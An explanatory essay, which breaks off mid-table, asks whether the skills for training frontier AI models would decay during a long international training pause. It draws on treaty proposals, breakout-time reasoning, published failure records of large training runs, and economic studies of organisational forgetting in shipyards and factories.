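# Would the know-how to train frontier AI survive a long training pause?

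## What is a training pause, and why does know-how matter to it?

A training pause is an agreed halt, lasting years or decades, to the training of AI models above a set size. Most people who call for one expect that companies will otherwise build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. A pause would stop the largest training runs, but the engineers, their notes and software, the clusters of chips and the finished models would still exist, and a government that changed its mind could use them to resume training. How fast it could do so depends partly on hardware, which inspectors can count, and partly on know-how, which they can't count and which may be lost over time. Know-how here means everything that people and organisations must know to train a frontier model successfully, whether or not it is written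 down.

### How a frontier training run works

A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its time, meant to produce a model as capable as the best. A team first gathers trillions of words of text and computer code, removes duplicates and junk, and decides how much of the data should be code or mathematics and which languages to include. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

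The team next trains a series of much smaller models, because the full run costs too much to repeat. It measures each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow, so the team extends that curve to choose the size of the full model, the amount of data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the model makes at each step. The full run often uses at least a thousand times as much computation as the trial runs, and choices that work in a small model sometimes fail in a large one.

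The main run on a large cluster is called pre-training. Thousands of specialised chips, sometimes many tens of thousands, work through the data in batches. The model predicts each next token, and software measures the error against the real text (the "loss") and slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce it. Parameters, also called weights, are the billions of numbers that make up the model. The run lasts weeks or months. Chips fail, network links drop, and the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Engineers must then decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change a setting, while an expensive cluster stands idle or does useless work.

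A pre-trained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant until it goes through post-training. Staff first train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. For pre-training, a standard approximation gives the total:

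C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses on each token and D is the number of tokens. The factor of 6 is there because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction. Training a model with 40 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

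### Two designs for a pause

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

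That is a low ceiling, below the training compute of two models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. If each chip manages 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, someone training a model secretly within that limit would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

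Capping computation doesn't stop progress by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better data and algorithms would keep raising what a model of a given size can do. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 after a little over four years and 10^22 after a little over eight, an amount nobody would be monitoring. So the draft also restricts research on frontier training methods. The draft would stay in force for as long as AI development remained catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades.

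Plan A, the proposal at the centre of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has a pause that comes later and at a much higher level. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and Plan A is its recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the July announcement of *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial digest, says the deal begins with a temporary halt to new training runs, after which training resumes in the open.

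*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a plan in which companies train stronger models in monitored data centres from the early 2030s, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. Around 2035 they stop at AI on the level of top human experts. They spend the next several years using those systems to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably want what its developers intend, and the restrictions lift in about 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that his team would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

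Verifying a pause depends on finding the chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert effort using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway feedback loop of AI improving AI. The AI Futures Project prefers a short full pause to a long one, partly because it fears such covert efforts and partly because treaties break. It calls a long, nearly complete MIRI-style halt Plan S, and thinks that even a well-implemented Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into a new race. If that is right, it matters in practice what competitors would still know how to do when the race resumed.

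The case that know-how would decay is much stronger for a pause like the one in the MIRI draft, especially if it begins soon, than for the one in Plan A. Under the MIRI draft, the last frontier run ends when the agreement takes effect, and a whole generation of engineers might retire without seeing another. Under Plan A, frontier training continues into the mid-2030s, at more companies than before and with published methods, and the planned pause lasts about five years. By then AI would also match the best human experts at almost every task, presumably including AI research, so any loss of human know-how might hardly matter.

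Neither design was close to adoption in late 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole AI industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). On 30 November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and backed waiting periods of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help build its successors. Replying for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then seek an international deal.

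### Breakout time

Breakout time, the usual measure of whether an arms agreement leaves enough warning, comes from nuclear diplomacy. In the talks that led to the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, it meant the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to build one. US officials put Iran's pre-deal breakout time at two or three months. The deal aimed for at least a year, so that other governments would have time to notice and respond. It achieved this by capping Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh, without trying to reduce what Iranian physicists knew.

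For AI, breakout time is how long a state would need to build a forbidden AI system after deciding to abandon an agreement's limits. A September 2026 proposal would base a pause on breakout time. Governments would choose whatever mix of limits kept a violator two to three years away from dangerous capabilities, rather than set a permanent limit on model size. The proposal defines these capabilities as an AI's ability to improve itself without human help or to facilitate attacks with biological weapons. Governments could lengthen breakout time by allowing fewer chips or destroying the weights of the strongest models. If someone leaked a better algorithm, they would tighten the limits to compensate.

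The target is longer than Iran's because the estimate is less certain. Having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest, but a strong AI model helps its owner build a stronger one, so the last stretch may go fastest. If the true time were a third of the estimate, an estimate of three years would still leave a year to act, but an estimate of one year would leave only four months, which might not be enough.

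The proposal bases its timing on what a *skilled* team with ample resources could do, which assumes that such a team is available. That is a sensibly cautious assumption in the first year of a pause, but it may be wrong by the twentieth.

If a government seized a monitored data centre with 10,000 H100s, again at 10^15 useful operations a second each, the cluster would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours and complete a run of 10^26 in just under four months. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so these figures can't be used to forecast breakout time. But with the chips already in place, the computing could take only months if the run works the first time, which depends largely on know-how.

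Scher and colleagues acknowledge a concern that their draft leaves breakout time too short because it allows AI chips to remain in existence. They say that dismantling the chips and the industry behind them might extend it to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and rely on verification and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time. A state with chips but no suitable building would not have to wait very long either. Finke cites figures showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the quickest schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. If hardware would delay a state so little, it would be useful to know whether lost skill would add to the delay.

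### Where the know-how resides

Some know-how is explicit knowledge, which people can store and pass on as text, code, diagrams or data. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can, and that people pass on mainly through shared practice. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed the idea in the 1950s, and riding a bicycle is the standard example. In a training run, the learning rate is explicit because it is a number in a file. An engineer's sense that a particular jump in the loss will settle by itself, and that restarting would waste a day, is tacit, at least until she works out what she was responding to and writes it up. A company that expected a pause could try to make more of its tacit knowledge explicit in this way.

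Individuals hold much of the tacit know-how. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to contribute to the research their draft would restrict. They see this as an advantage because a small group is easier to monitor. But retirements and career changes could also shrink such a small group substantially within a couple of decades.

A working team knows more than its members do separately. No single engineer understands the data pipeline, the network, the chips' software and the post-training in full detail. The team also knows who can diagnose which fault and whose warnings to take seriously. It loses this shared knowledge when it disbands, even if every member stays in the field.

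Records and code are the explicit part of know-how. They include training software, configuration files, logs of past runs, internal reports, and published papers. They survive as long as somebody keeps them and the machines that can run the code, but they contain only what their writers thought worth recording.

Trained models are the newest store of know-how, and older technologies had no real equivalent. Scher and colleagues mention that large technology companies were already claiming in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. A model that can write training software can still write it after ten years in storage, whereas engineers age and move to other jobs. A state could also start from the stored model's weights, so it might not have to repeat the whole training run.

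One hypothesis is that the important know-how is mostly tacit and decays without practice on very large runs. A state that broke out after ten or twenty years would have to relearn it through failed runs and lost months, so breakout time would grow as the pause went on. The other hypothesis is that records, smaller permitted runs and the models themselves would preserve the know-how, and breakout time would stay about as long as the hardware alone would make it.

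The first hypothesis requires both that know-how decays and that relearning it lengthens a violator's breakout time. A state that needs a year to build a data centre can use that year to retrain its engineers on whatever chips it already has, so six months of relearning would add nothing to its breakout time. If a state takes over a working cluster instead, relearning would add the full six months.

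## What do teams learn only by running very large training runs?

Training runs below the frontier also break down. When the open-source project LLM360 trained K2, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 480 chips, hardware failed almost every week. One failed chip stopped the whole job, because in ordinary training all the chips work in lockstep and wait for the slowest. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team replaced the faulty machine with one of four spares and restarted from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model. A team has little reason to learn the skills needed for large runs until a routine like this stops working, as it does on a cluster two hundred times larger.

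### Keeping the cluster running

The best-known failure record is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of pre-training a 405-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips. The job stopped 466 times, including 47 times for planned maintenance. The other 419 stops were unexpected, about one every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused roughly 78% of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. According to Tom's Hardware, only three incidents needed much manual work, and software handled the rest.

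If failures are independent of each other, a cluster with six times as many chips fails six times as often. On 100,000 chips, Meta's rate would mean a failure about every 30 minutes:

(54 × 24 hours ÷ 419) × (16,384 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.51 hours

Meta has since trained at about that scale, and failures were more frequent than the arithmetic suggests. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. The failure rate had fallen between two of Meta's smaller jobs. If each server holds eight chips, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and a later job on 32,000 chips had 2.3. At that lower rate, 100,000 chips would fail once every 50 minutes. Training at the larger scale therefore failed nearly three times as often as a team would have predicted from its own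 recent experience.

Restarting also takes longer on a bigger cluster. The standard method restarts every chip from the last checkpoint, and at 100,000 chips this took Meta up to 10 minutes, even after its engineers had shortened the process. Just reopening the connections between chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and 10 minutes lost each time, the cluster does useful work only 44% of the time, so a run that needed three months of uninterrupted computing would take nearly seven months.

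Salpekar and colleagues got around this by dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand chips. Each group trains a complete copy of the model on its own share of the data. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and that group later copies the current weights from a working one and rejoins. The change cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. Other researchers had already proposed the general idea, but making it work at this size meant writing new communication software, because the standard library couldn't add or remove groups during a run.

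OpenAI concentrated on the network. A single broken link used to crash a training job or stall it for many seconds, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). Over two years, OpenAI, Microsoft and several chip makers developed a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any path that loses data. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reports that four switches needed rebooting during a run on 75,000 chips. In the case it describes in detail, the reboot itself had no effect on the job. During a run on 50,000 chips, a faulty optical part cut the speed by about a quarter for a minute, and then the job recovered by itself.

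Before this, people did much of that work. In StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), a podcast transcript, OpenAI engineers describe being woken at night when a big run broke. One remembers network staff looking sad in the cafeteria because they didn't know why a run had stopped. They say that with the new protocol, links fail all the time and the researchers don't notice.

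This kind of know-how can outlast the careers of the people who gained it, because a team that works out the cause of a bad few months can build the fix into software or network cards. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also built its fixes into software. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 chips, with a system that routinely detects faults and recovers from them. A government that seized a working cluster with its software would get much of this know-how. If it had the chips but not the software, it might start closer to Meta's 44%.

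Some of the experience also goes out of date. Faulty processors, once the leading cause of interruptions, accounted for 7% of them in Meta's 32,000-chip job. Faults in the devices attached to each server's internal data connections had gone from negligible to 18%, partly because of a bug in the built-in software of some storage drives. A few lessons concern things outside the cluster. When tens of thousands of chips start or stop work together, the swing in power demand is large enough to destabilise the electricity grid, so OpenAI brings its large jobs up to speed slowly.

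### Wrong values and sudden jumps in the loss

Sometimes a chip keeps working but produces wrong results, which is harder to deal with than a chip that dies. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes it mostly to hidden defects that show up only under certain conditions or after long stress, with no warning to the user. The wrong value can spread because the chips pool their results at every step. Silent data corruption happens regularly at frontier scale. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions of the Llama 3 run, and Google's estimate of one case every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

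Of the 678 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job, 37 were numerical problems of this sort. Automation handled most of the others well, but these often needed people, and investigating one could take from several hours to several days. All 37 came from seven machines. In one case the engineers found that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, had abruptly jumped by more than ten million. They identified the machine that had held those parameters and ran diagnostics on it. Afterwards they built a test that runs the same small piece of training on many machines and compares the results, which should be identical. The next team can use the test without repeating the investigation. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) proposes software that flags suspicious updates during the run and recomputes the latest step.

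Corruption, bad data, a badly chosen learning rate or an ordinary software bug can cause a sudden jump in the loss. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) uses the term "loss spike" only for a jump that doesn't recover within a certain period, and reports that developers took turns on call to restart the job by hand. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* recounts that Google's procedure for its PaLM model was to skip the offending batch of data, adjust the learning rate and restart from a checkpoint.

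That recipe is easy to write down, but it's harder to know when to use it, because many alarming signs go away by themselves. In 2025 OpenAI published a recorded discussion among the people who trained GPT-4.5, then its largest model. Asked how often a run had looked really bad and then turned out fine, one of them said probably about half the time. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording, quotes a team member who compared judging the health of a run to "reading tea leaves".

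This is probably the clearest example of tacit knowledge in the whole process, but its value is hard to estimate. A team without it could restart at every alarm. If OpenAI's experience is typical, about half of those restarts would be unnecessary, but they would waste much less time and compute than ignoring a real fault for weeks.

### Splitting a model across chips and buildings

A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs a good deal more memory, so engineers have to divide the model. They can split the calculations within each layer, give different layers to different groups of chips, cut long texts into pieces, and run several copies of the model on different data. Usually they do all four at once. *How Hard Is It to Train a Large Language Model* describes one configuration for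 Llama 3.1 that splits the work 8, 9, 2 and 4 ways respectively, which takes 8 × 9 × 2 × 4 = 576 chips.

These choices constrain each other, and the best combination depends on which chips have fast connections between them. A poor choice often leaves chips waiting for data without crashing the run. Meta got about 38 to 43% of its chips' theoretical peak speed when it trained Llama 3. The Chinese company DeepSeek got about 21% with DeepSeek-V3, whose design requires much more communication between chips. If an inexperienced team got 20% on a model where an experienced team would get 40%, its run would take twice as long on the same hardware.

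Above a certain size, a training run needs more chips than fit in one building. Meta's network for 100,000 chips spans several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one between neighbouring chips in a rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore keep each copy of the model inside a single building, because the chips running a copy exchange data constantly, whereas the copies combine their corrections only once per step. OpenAI also needed more than one cluster to get enough chips for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in the recording that the team couldn't have trained the model on the software it had used for GPT-4.

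Teams can practise some of this without a giant cluster. Meta couldn't regularly book 100,000 AI chips for software tests, so its engineers wrote a simulator that runs on ordinary processors, skipping most of the arithmetic but keeping the coordination. In one test at full scale, the procedure by which groups of chips agree on which of them are still working took 9 seconds, a serious delay when a whole training step takes about 20. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available, and the procedure took the same time on the real cluster. The simulator doesn't help with faults in the AI chips or in the code that runs on them.

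### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

OpenAI began work on GPT-4.5 about two years before its release, knowing that a big new cluster was coming. It aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Preparation took about a year, much of it spent finding out which improvements would still work at full size. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes how the team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it trusted, and added new features one at a time in a series of large trial runs, checking whether each gain held up as the models grew.

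Even after all that, the researchers say that the way different parts of the design scaled was one of the bigger surprises of the project. It's hard to see how they could have learned this without doing the run. However carefully a team extrapolates from small models, it finds out how good its extrapolations are only when it trains the large one, and OpenAI says it keeps revising its extrapolation method as it goes. After a long pause, a team might still have the old curves, but it would have no recent check on whether they held for new data or a new design.

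In the discussion, Tootoonchian also explains why 100,000 chips are so much harder to use than 10,000. In Hamamoto's summary, each component is as reliable as before, but the system fails ten times as often, and faults too rare to notice on the smaller cluster can become catastrophic on the larger one. OpenAI almost always launches a big run with many problems still unsolved and fixes them during the run. According to Deciphr AI's notes, failures were most frequent early on, when the hardware was new, and became much rarer as staff learned the causes. A similar effect may account for part of the gap between Meta's 18 minutes and the 50 minutes expected from its earlier job. One participant, a member of one of the most experienced teams in the world, recalls loosely that the estimated time to completion kept shifting, "from, let's say, two years to something tangible".

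The project's best-known bug crashed the run occasionally, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps, which would have been easy to ignore. There were also several other symptoms that seemed unrelated. The team voted on the most likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a bug in torch.sum. This is a basic function for adding numbers in PyTorch, a free software library widely used by AI developers. OpenAI's data happened to trigger a rarely used part of the function's code, which then accessed the wrong memory. A single fix made all the symptoms go away.

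This story gives only mixed support to the idea that skill at large runs is mostly intuition. The experts' intuition ranked the real cause last. The team solved the problem because it had a habit of not tolerating unexplained crashes, and because an engineer read through the code until they found the faulty line. That habit is part of know-how, and a new team might lack it, but fixing the bug in the shared library removes it for everyone.

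GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and, by the team's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort. Much of the difficulty was in making the specialists' choices fit together. The model's architecture affects how efficiently the chips can run it, and the limits of the hardware affect which architectures are worth considering. Researchers and hardware specialists were therefore working closely together six to nine months before the launch. On the later podcast, the engineers responsible for using OpenAI's chips efficiently say they sit next to the researchers and talk to them every day. No one could pass on that working relationship in a document. New staff could presumably develop their own, but it would take them some months of working together, and some failures.

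Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hosted the discussion and asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pre-training, guessed five to ten people. That is far fewer than the hundreds who had just finished GPT-4.5, and someone who doubts that know-how matters could cite the guess as strong evidence.

However, Altman had asked about a team from OpenAI with everything the company now knew and all its systems in place. Those five to ten people would have working training software, data that colleagues had already cleaned, a record of the settings that had succeeded the first time, and tools for distinguishing hardware faults from bugs. They would also be among the few people anywhere who had done this before, and could easily ask the others for help. Paino was therefore guessing how much labour remains when a company already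 has the know-how. Five to ten good engineers with published papers and a borrowed cluster would have a much bigger job, and we can't tell from Paino's guess how much bigger.

The team found a run of GPT-4's size much easier to contemplate after going through a larger one, which suggests that most of the difficulty lies in reaching a new size for the first time. This matters for a pause because a violator with good records would be repeating a solved problem if the forbidden system needed no more computation than the last run before the agreement. If it needed ten times more, even veterans of the earlier runs would be doing something new.

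### How much does skill matter next to computing power?

If the performance of the best models came almost entirely from the amount of computation, perhaps a loss of skill would hardly matter. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure the contributions separately. They gathered scores and training details for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

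ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, adjusted for lucky guesses, and C is the computation used to train it. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models do, on average, than their computation and date would predict. The residual is what is specific to the individual model. The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times as much computation would lift a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

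The researchers can also express the other terms as the extra computation that would have had the same effect. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as multiplying computation by 7.5. The developer effects ranged widely. DeepSeek used its computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Among models from the same company, the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the 10th.

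Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition, which divides the variation in scores among the factors by averaging what each one adds over every possible order of adding them. Scale explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Company effects explain 14 to 34%, depending on the sample. Nearly half of the variation in the full sample remains as differences between individual models.

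At the frontier, however, the researchers concluded that scale explains 80 to 90% of differences in performance. They compared the top-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, GPT-4.5, and found that computation accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. Training computation rose almost 5,000-fold between the two models, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress. The computation figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate and may be well off, but scale remained the main driver when the researchers removed all such estimates. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have led the field since.

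Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that a pause would gain much from fading skill. A violator with plenty of chips could get most of the way to a frontier model without the leading companies' private tricks. I think that reading is fair for private tricks.

But the study doesn't show what a team without know-how would achieve, because all 809 models came from teams that finished. The data don't include models that companies abandoned after a month because the loss kept exploding, or models that companies never trained because they couldn't get thousands of chips to work together. The study could therefore understate how much know-how matters.

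The measure of computation has a related gap. Mertens and colleagues use the standard approximation, which is based only on the size of the finished model and the amount of training data, so it leaves out abandoned runs and trial runs. A team that succeeded on its third attempt therefore looks as efficient as one that succeeded on its first, though it may have used three times the computation and taken a year longer.

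Skill and scale were also correlated. The companies that did the largest runs had generally worked up through smaller ones, so there are no huge runs by beginners to compare them with. If a company needs large-run skill to use 100,000 chips at all, the regression will attribute much of that skill's value to computation. Test scores also don't measure how many months the developer needed, which would determine whether lost skill adds to breakout time.

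## How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have measured how fast skill fades in shipyards, factories and shops. Their estimates of the loss range from about a quarter of an organisation's experience every month to perhaps none, partly because they measured it in different ways.

### The learning curve and the forgetting equation

The learning curve goes back to 1936, as Benkard recounts in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), when T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft got cheaper to build in a regular way. Every time a factory doubled the total number of planes it had built, the labour needed for the next one fell by about 20%. Economists usually write the curve like this:

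c = a × K^(−b)

Here c is the labour needed for one more unit, K is the stock of experience, a is the labour needed when K is 1, and b sets how fast the labour per unit falls as K grows. Each doubling of K cuts that labour by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), so Wright's 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

In Wright's version, K is simply everything the factory has ever built, so it can only grow. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed this in a 1990 study of wartime shipyards by letting old experience fade:

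K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

The retention rate, λ, is the share of last month's experience that still counts this month, and q is the number of units produced in a month. If λ is 1, the factory forgets nothing. If λ is below 1 and production stops, K shrinks by the same proportion every month, so it has a half-life:

half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(λ)

A monthly retention rate (λ) of 0.75 gives a half-life of 2.4 months, 0.95 gives 13.5 months and 0.96 gives 17 months. When λ is close to 1, a small error in it changes the half-life a lot, since 0.99 would give almost six years.

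A factory that produces at a steady rate eventually gains just enough experience each month to replace what it loses. K then stops growing at q ÷ (1 − λ), which for a λ of 0.96 is 25 months' worth of output. Costs level off too, much as they would at a factory that forgets nothing but has nothing left to learn. Benkard warns that data from steady production might fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting as well as a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. To tell the two apart, researchers need data from a factory whose output rises and falls.

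### Airliners and Liberty ships

Lockheed's L-1011 airliner is a good test because Lockheed built only 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and its output swung between 4 and 42 a year. Benkard obtained the labour hours for 238 of the planes. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose again, and they were still high in 1980, when output had recovered.

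An ordinary learning curve can't turn upwards, so Benkard looked for other causes. A strike stopped work for the last three months of 1977, but it had little effect on the schedule and left no sign of lasting damage. Lockheed might have kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, but then hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, and they peaked when output was high. Adding λ to the model cut the unexplained variation by more than three quarters.

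Benkard first estimated λ at 0.952. But in 1978 Lockheed had also started building a shorter version of the plane, and experience with one version counted for only about 70% as much towards the other. The first of the shorter planes therefore needed roughly 25% more labour than another plane of the old type would have. Once Benkard allowed for this, his estimate rose to 0.960, because the extra labour of learning to build a new plane was no longer counted as forgetting.

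At that rate, 61% of the experience would survive a year without production. Labour per plane rises less than proportionally as experience falls. If b is 0.63, as Benkard estimates, losing 39% of the experience raises labour per plane by about 36%, and losing half raises it by 55%.

Researchers disagree more about the Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that the United States built during the Second World War. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1999) reports that sixteen yards delivered 2,699 of them in four years, by far the largest production run of any class of ship. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes the complexity researcher César Hidalgo, says that Argote and her colleagues put the yards' loss of knowledge at 15 to 25% a month, and that Thompson later reduced this to between 3 and 6%. The first range implies a half-life of two to four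 months, and the second 11 to 23 months. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) concludes that the rate "may well be zero".

Two studies of the same ships can disagree this much because researchers can only infer forgetting from costs that are higher than the learning curve predicts. Anything else that raises costs can therefore look like forgetting. Thompson went back to the original records in the National Archives, which were detailed enough to let him account for changes in what each yard was building. When a yard switches to an unfamiliar type of ship, its hours per ship rise for a while, and a model that treats all ships as the same can only account for this by lowering λ. Benkard corrected a small error of the same kind when he allowed for the shorter airliner.

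Thompson also tried other formulas for the learning curve. The choice of formula could matter a good deal in yards that were expanding for much of the period, because if learning slows sooner than the formula assumes, the slowdown will also look like forgetting. His estimates deserve more weight than those from 1990 because he had better records and controlled for more factors. They don't show what would have happened if the yards had shut for several years.

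### What an organisation loses

An organisation can lose know-how even if none of its members forget anything. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists several ways this can happen: people leave, records go missing, technology becomes obsolete or stops working, and social networks decay. These losses probably happen at very different speeds, but a single λ combines them.

Individuals lose skill when they stop practising. In the laboratory experiment reported in Charles Bailey's *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (1989), paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to take a mechanical device apart and put it together, then repeated the task up to 114 days later. Time away and the amount originally learned explained 71% of the variation in how much they had forgotten, and how quickly they had learned made no difference. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011),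 Brachet and David studied ambulance companies and their crews to separate the skill that individuals lose from the skill that leaves with departing staff. They found that the companies did forget, and that individual skill decay was a sizable part of that forgetting.

Turnover can affect more workers than those who leave. Under Lockheed's union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up, and could displace junior workers when the company cut jobs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into work they had to learn. These moves also break up team routines by separating workers who know each other's habits. Benkard's data can't separate the loss caused by turnover from the loss caused by fading memory.

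Evidence from strikes suggests that turnover was important, because a strike stops production but most workers then return to the same jobs. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes later research on strikes at the L-1011 and MD-80 airliner plants by a team that included two former McDonnell Douglas economists. Costs soon returned to their usual level after the strikes, and managers who knew the production process well helped to limit the forgetting.

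Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, followed 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania for a year and a half. They found that the cost of each pizza fell as a shop gained experience, but that this experience also depreciated rapidly. Benkard says the retention rate he estimated for Lockheed is much higher than theirs. That fits his suggestion that forgetting is worst where work is labour-intensive, workers learn individually and turnover is high.

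The production studies offer less evidence on relations with suppliers. Benkard counted only Lockheed's own hours, which exclude work on the wings and tail because subcontractors built them. If a subcontractor lost its skills or closed, his λ wouldn't reflect the damage, except perhaps through the extra hours Lockheed spent fitting bad parts.

Knowledge that a company builds into its equipment and procedures seems to last much better. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) followed nearly 200,000 cars through an assembly plant over one year. The plant had just switched to a redesigned car and a new way of organising work, so its first shift started almost from scratch. Defects fell from about 70 per car to about 20 in eight weeks.

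Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second, staffed by new workers who had spent one week watching the first. Almost from the beginning, the newcomers made fewer defects than the first shift, and their rate stayed 5 to 10% lower on average. If the knowledge had been mainly in the first shift's heads and hands, they should have begun with something like 70 defects per car. Worker absences also had little effect on quality. In the 2013 version of the study, Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important in passing knowledge on but did not retain most of it. They link this to the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, if a worker reports that a part keeps jamming and an engineer changes the tool, the next shift benefits without hearing about the problem.

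The same plant had much more trouble with new products. When it added a second version of the car, defects on that version started high and took four weeks to fall to the level of the first. A third version still had about 16 defects per car at the end of the year, twice as many as the others. So a new crew could take over a familiar job almost immediately, but even experienced workers needed time to learn a new one. An AI company that resumed training after a pause would have new staff as well as new chips and a new model design.

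Levitt and colleagues also estimated a retention rate, and it looks terrible. Their weekly data give a λ of 0.965 a week, and their daily data imply 0.927. If production stopped, only 3 to 20% of the experience would remain after 45 weeks. Converted to months, this is as bad as the 1990 figure for the Liberty yards:

| Study | Organisation | Monthly retention rate | Half-life without production |
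|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty shipyards | 0.75 to 0.85 | 2.4 to 4.3 months |
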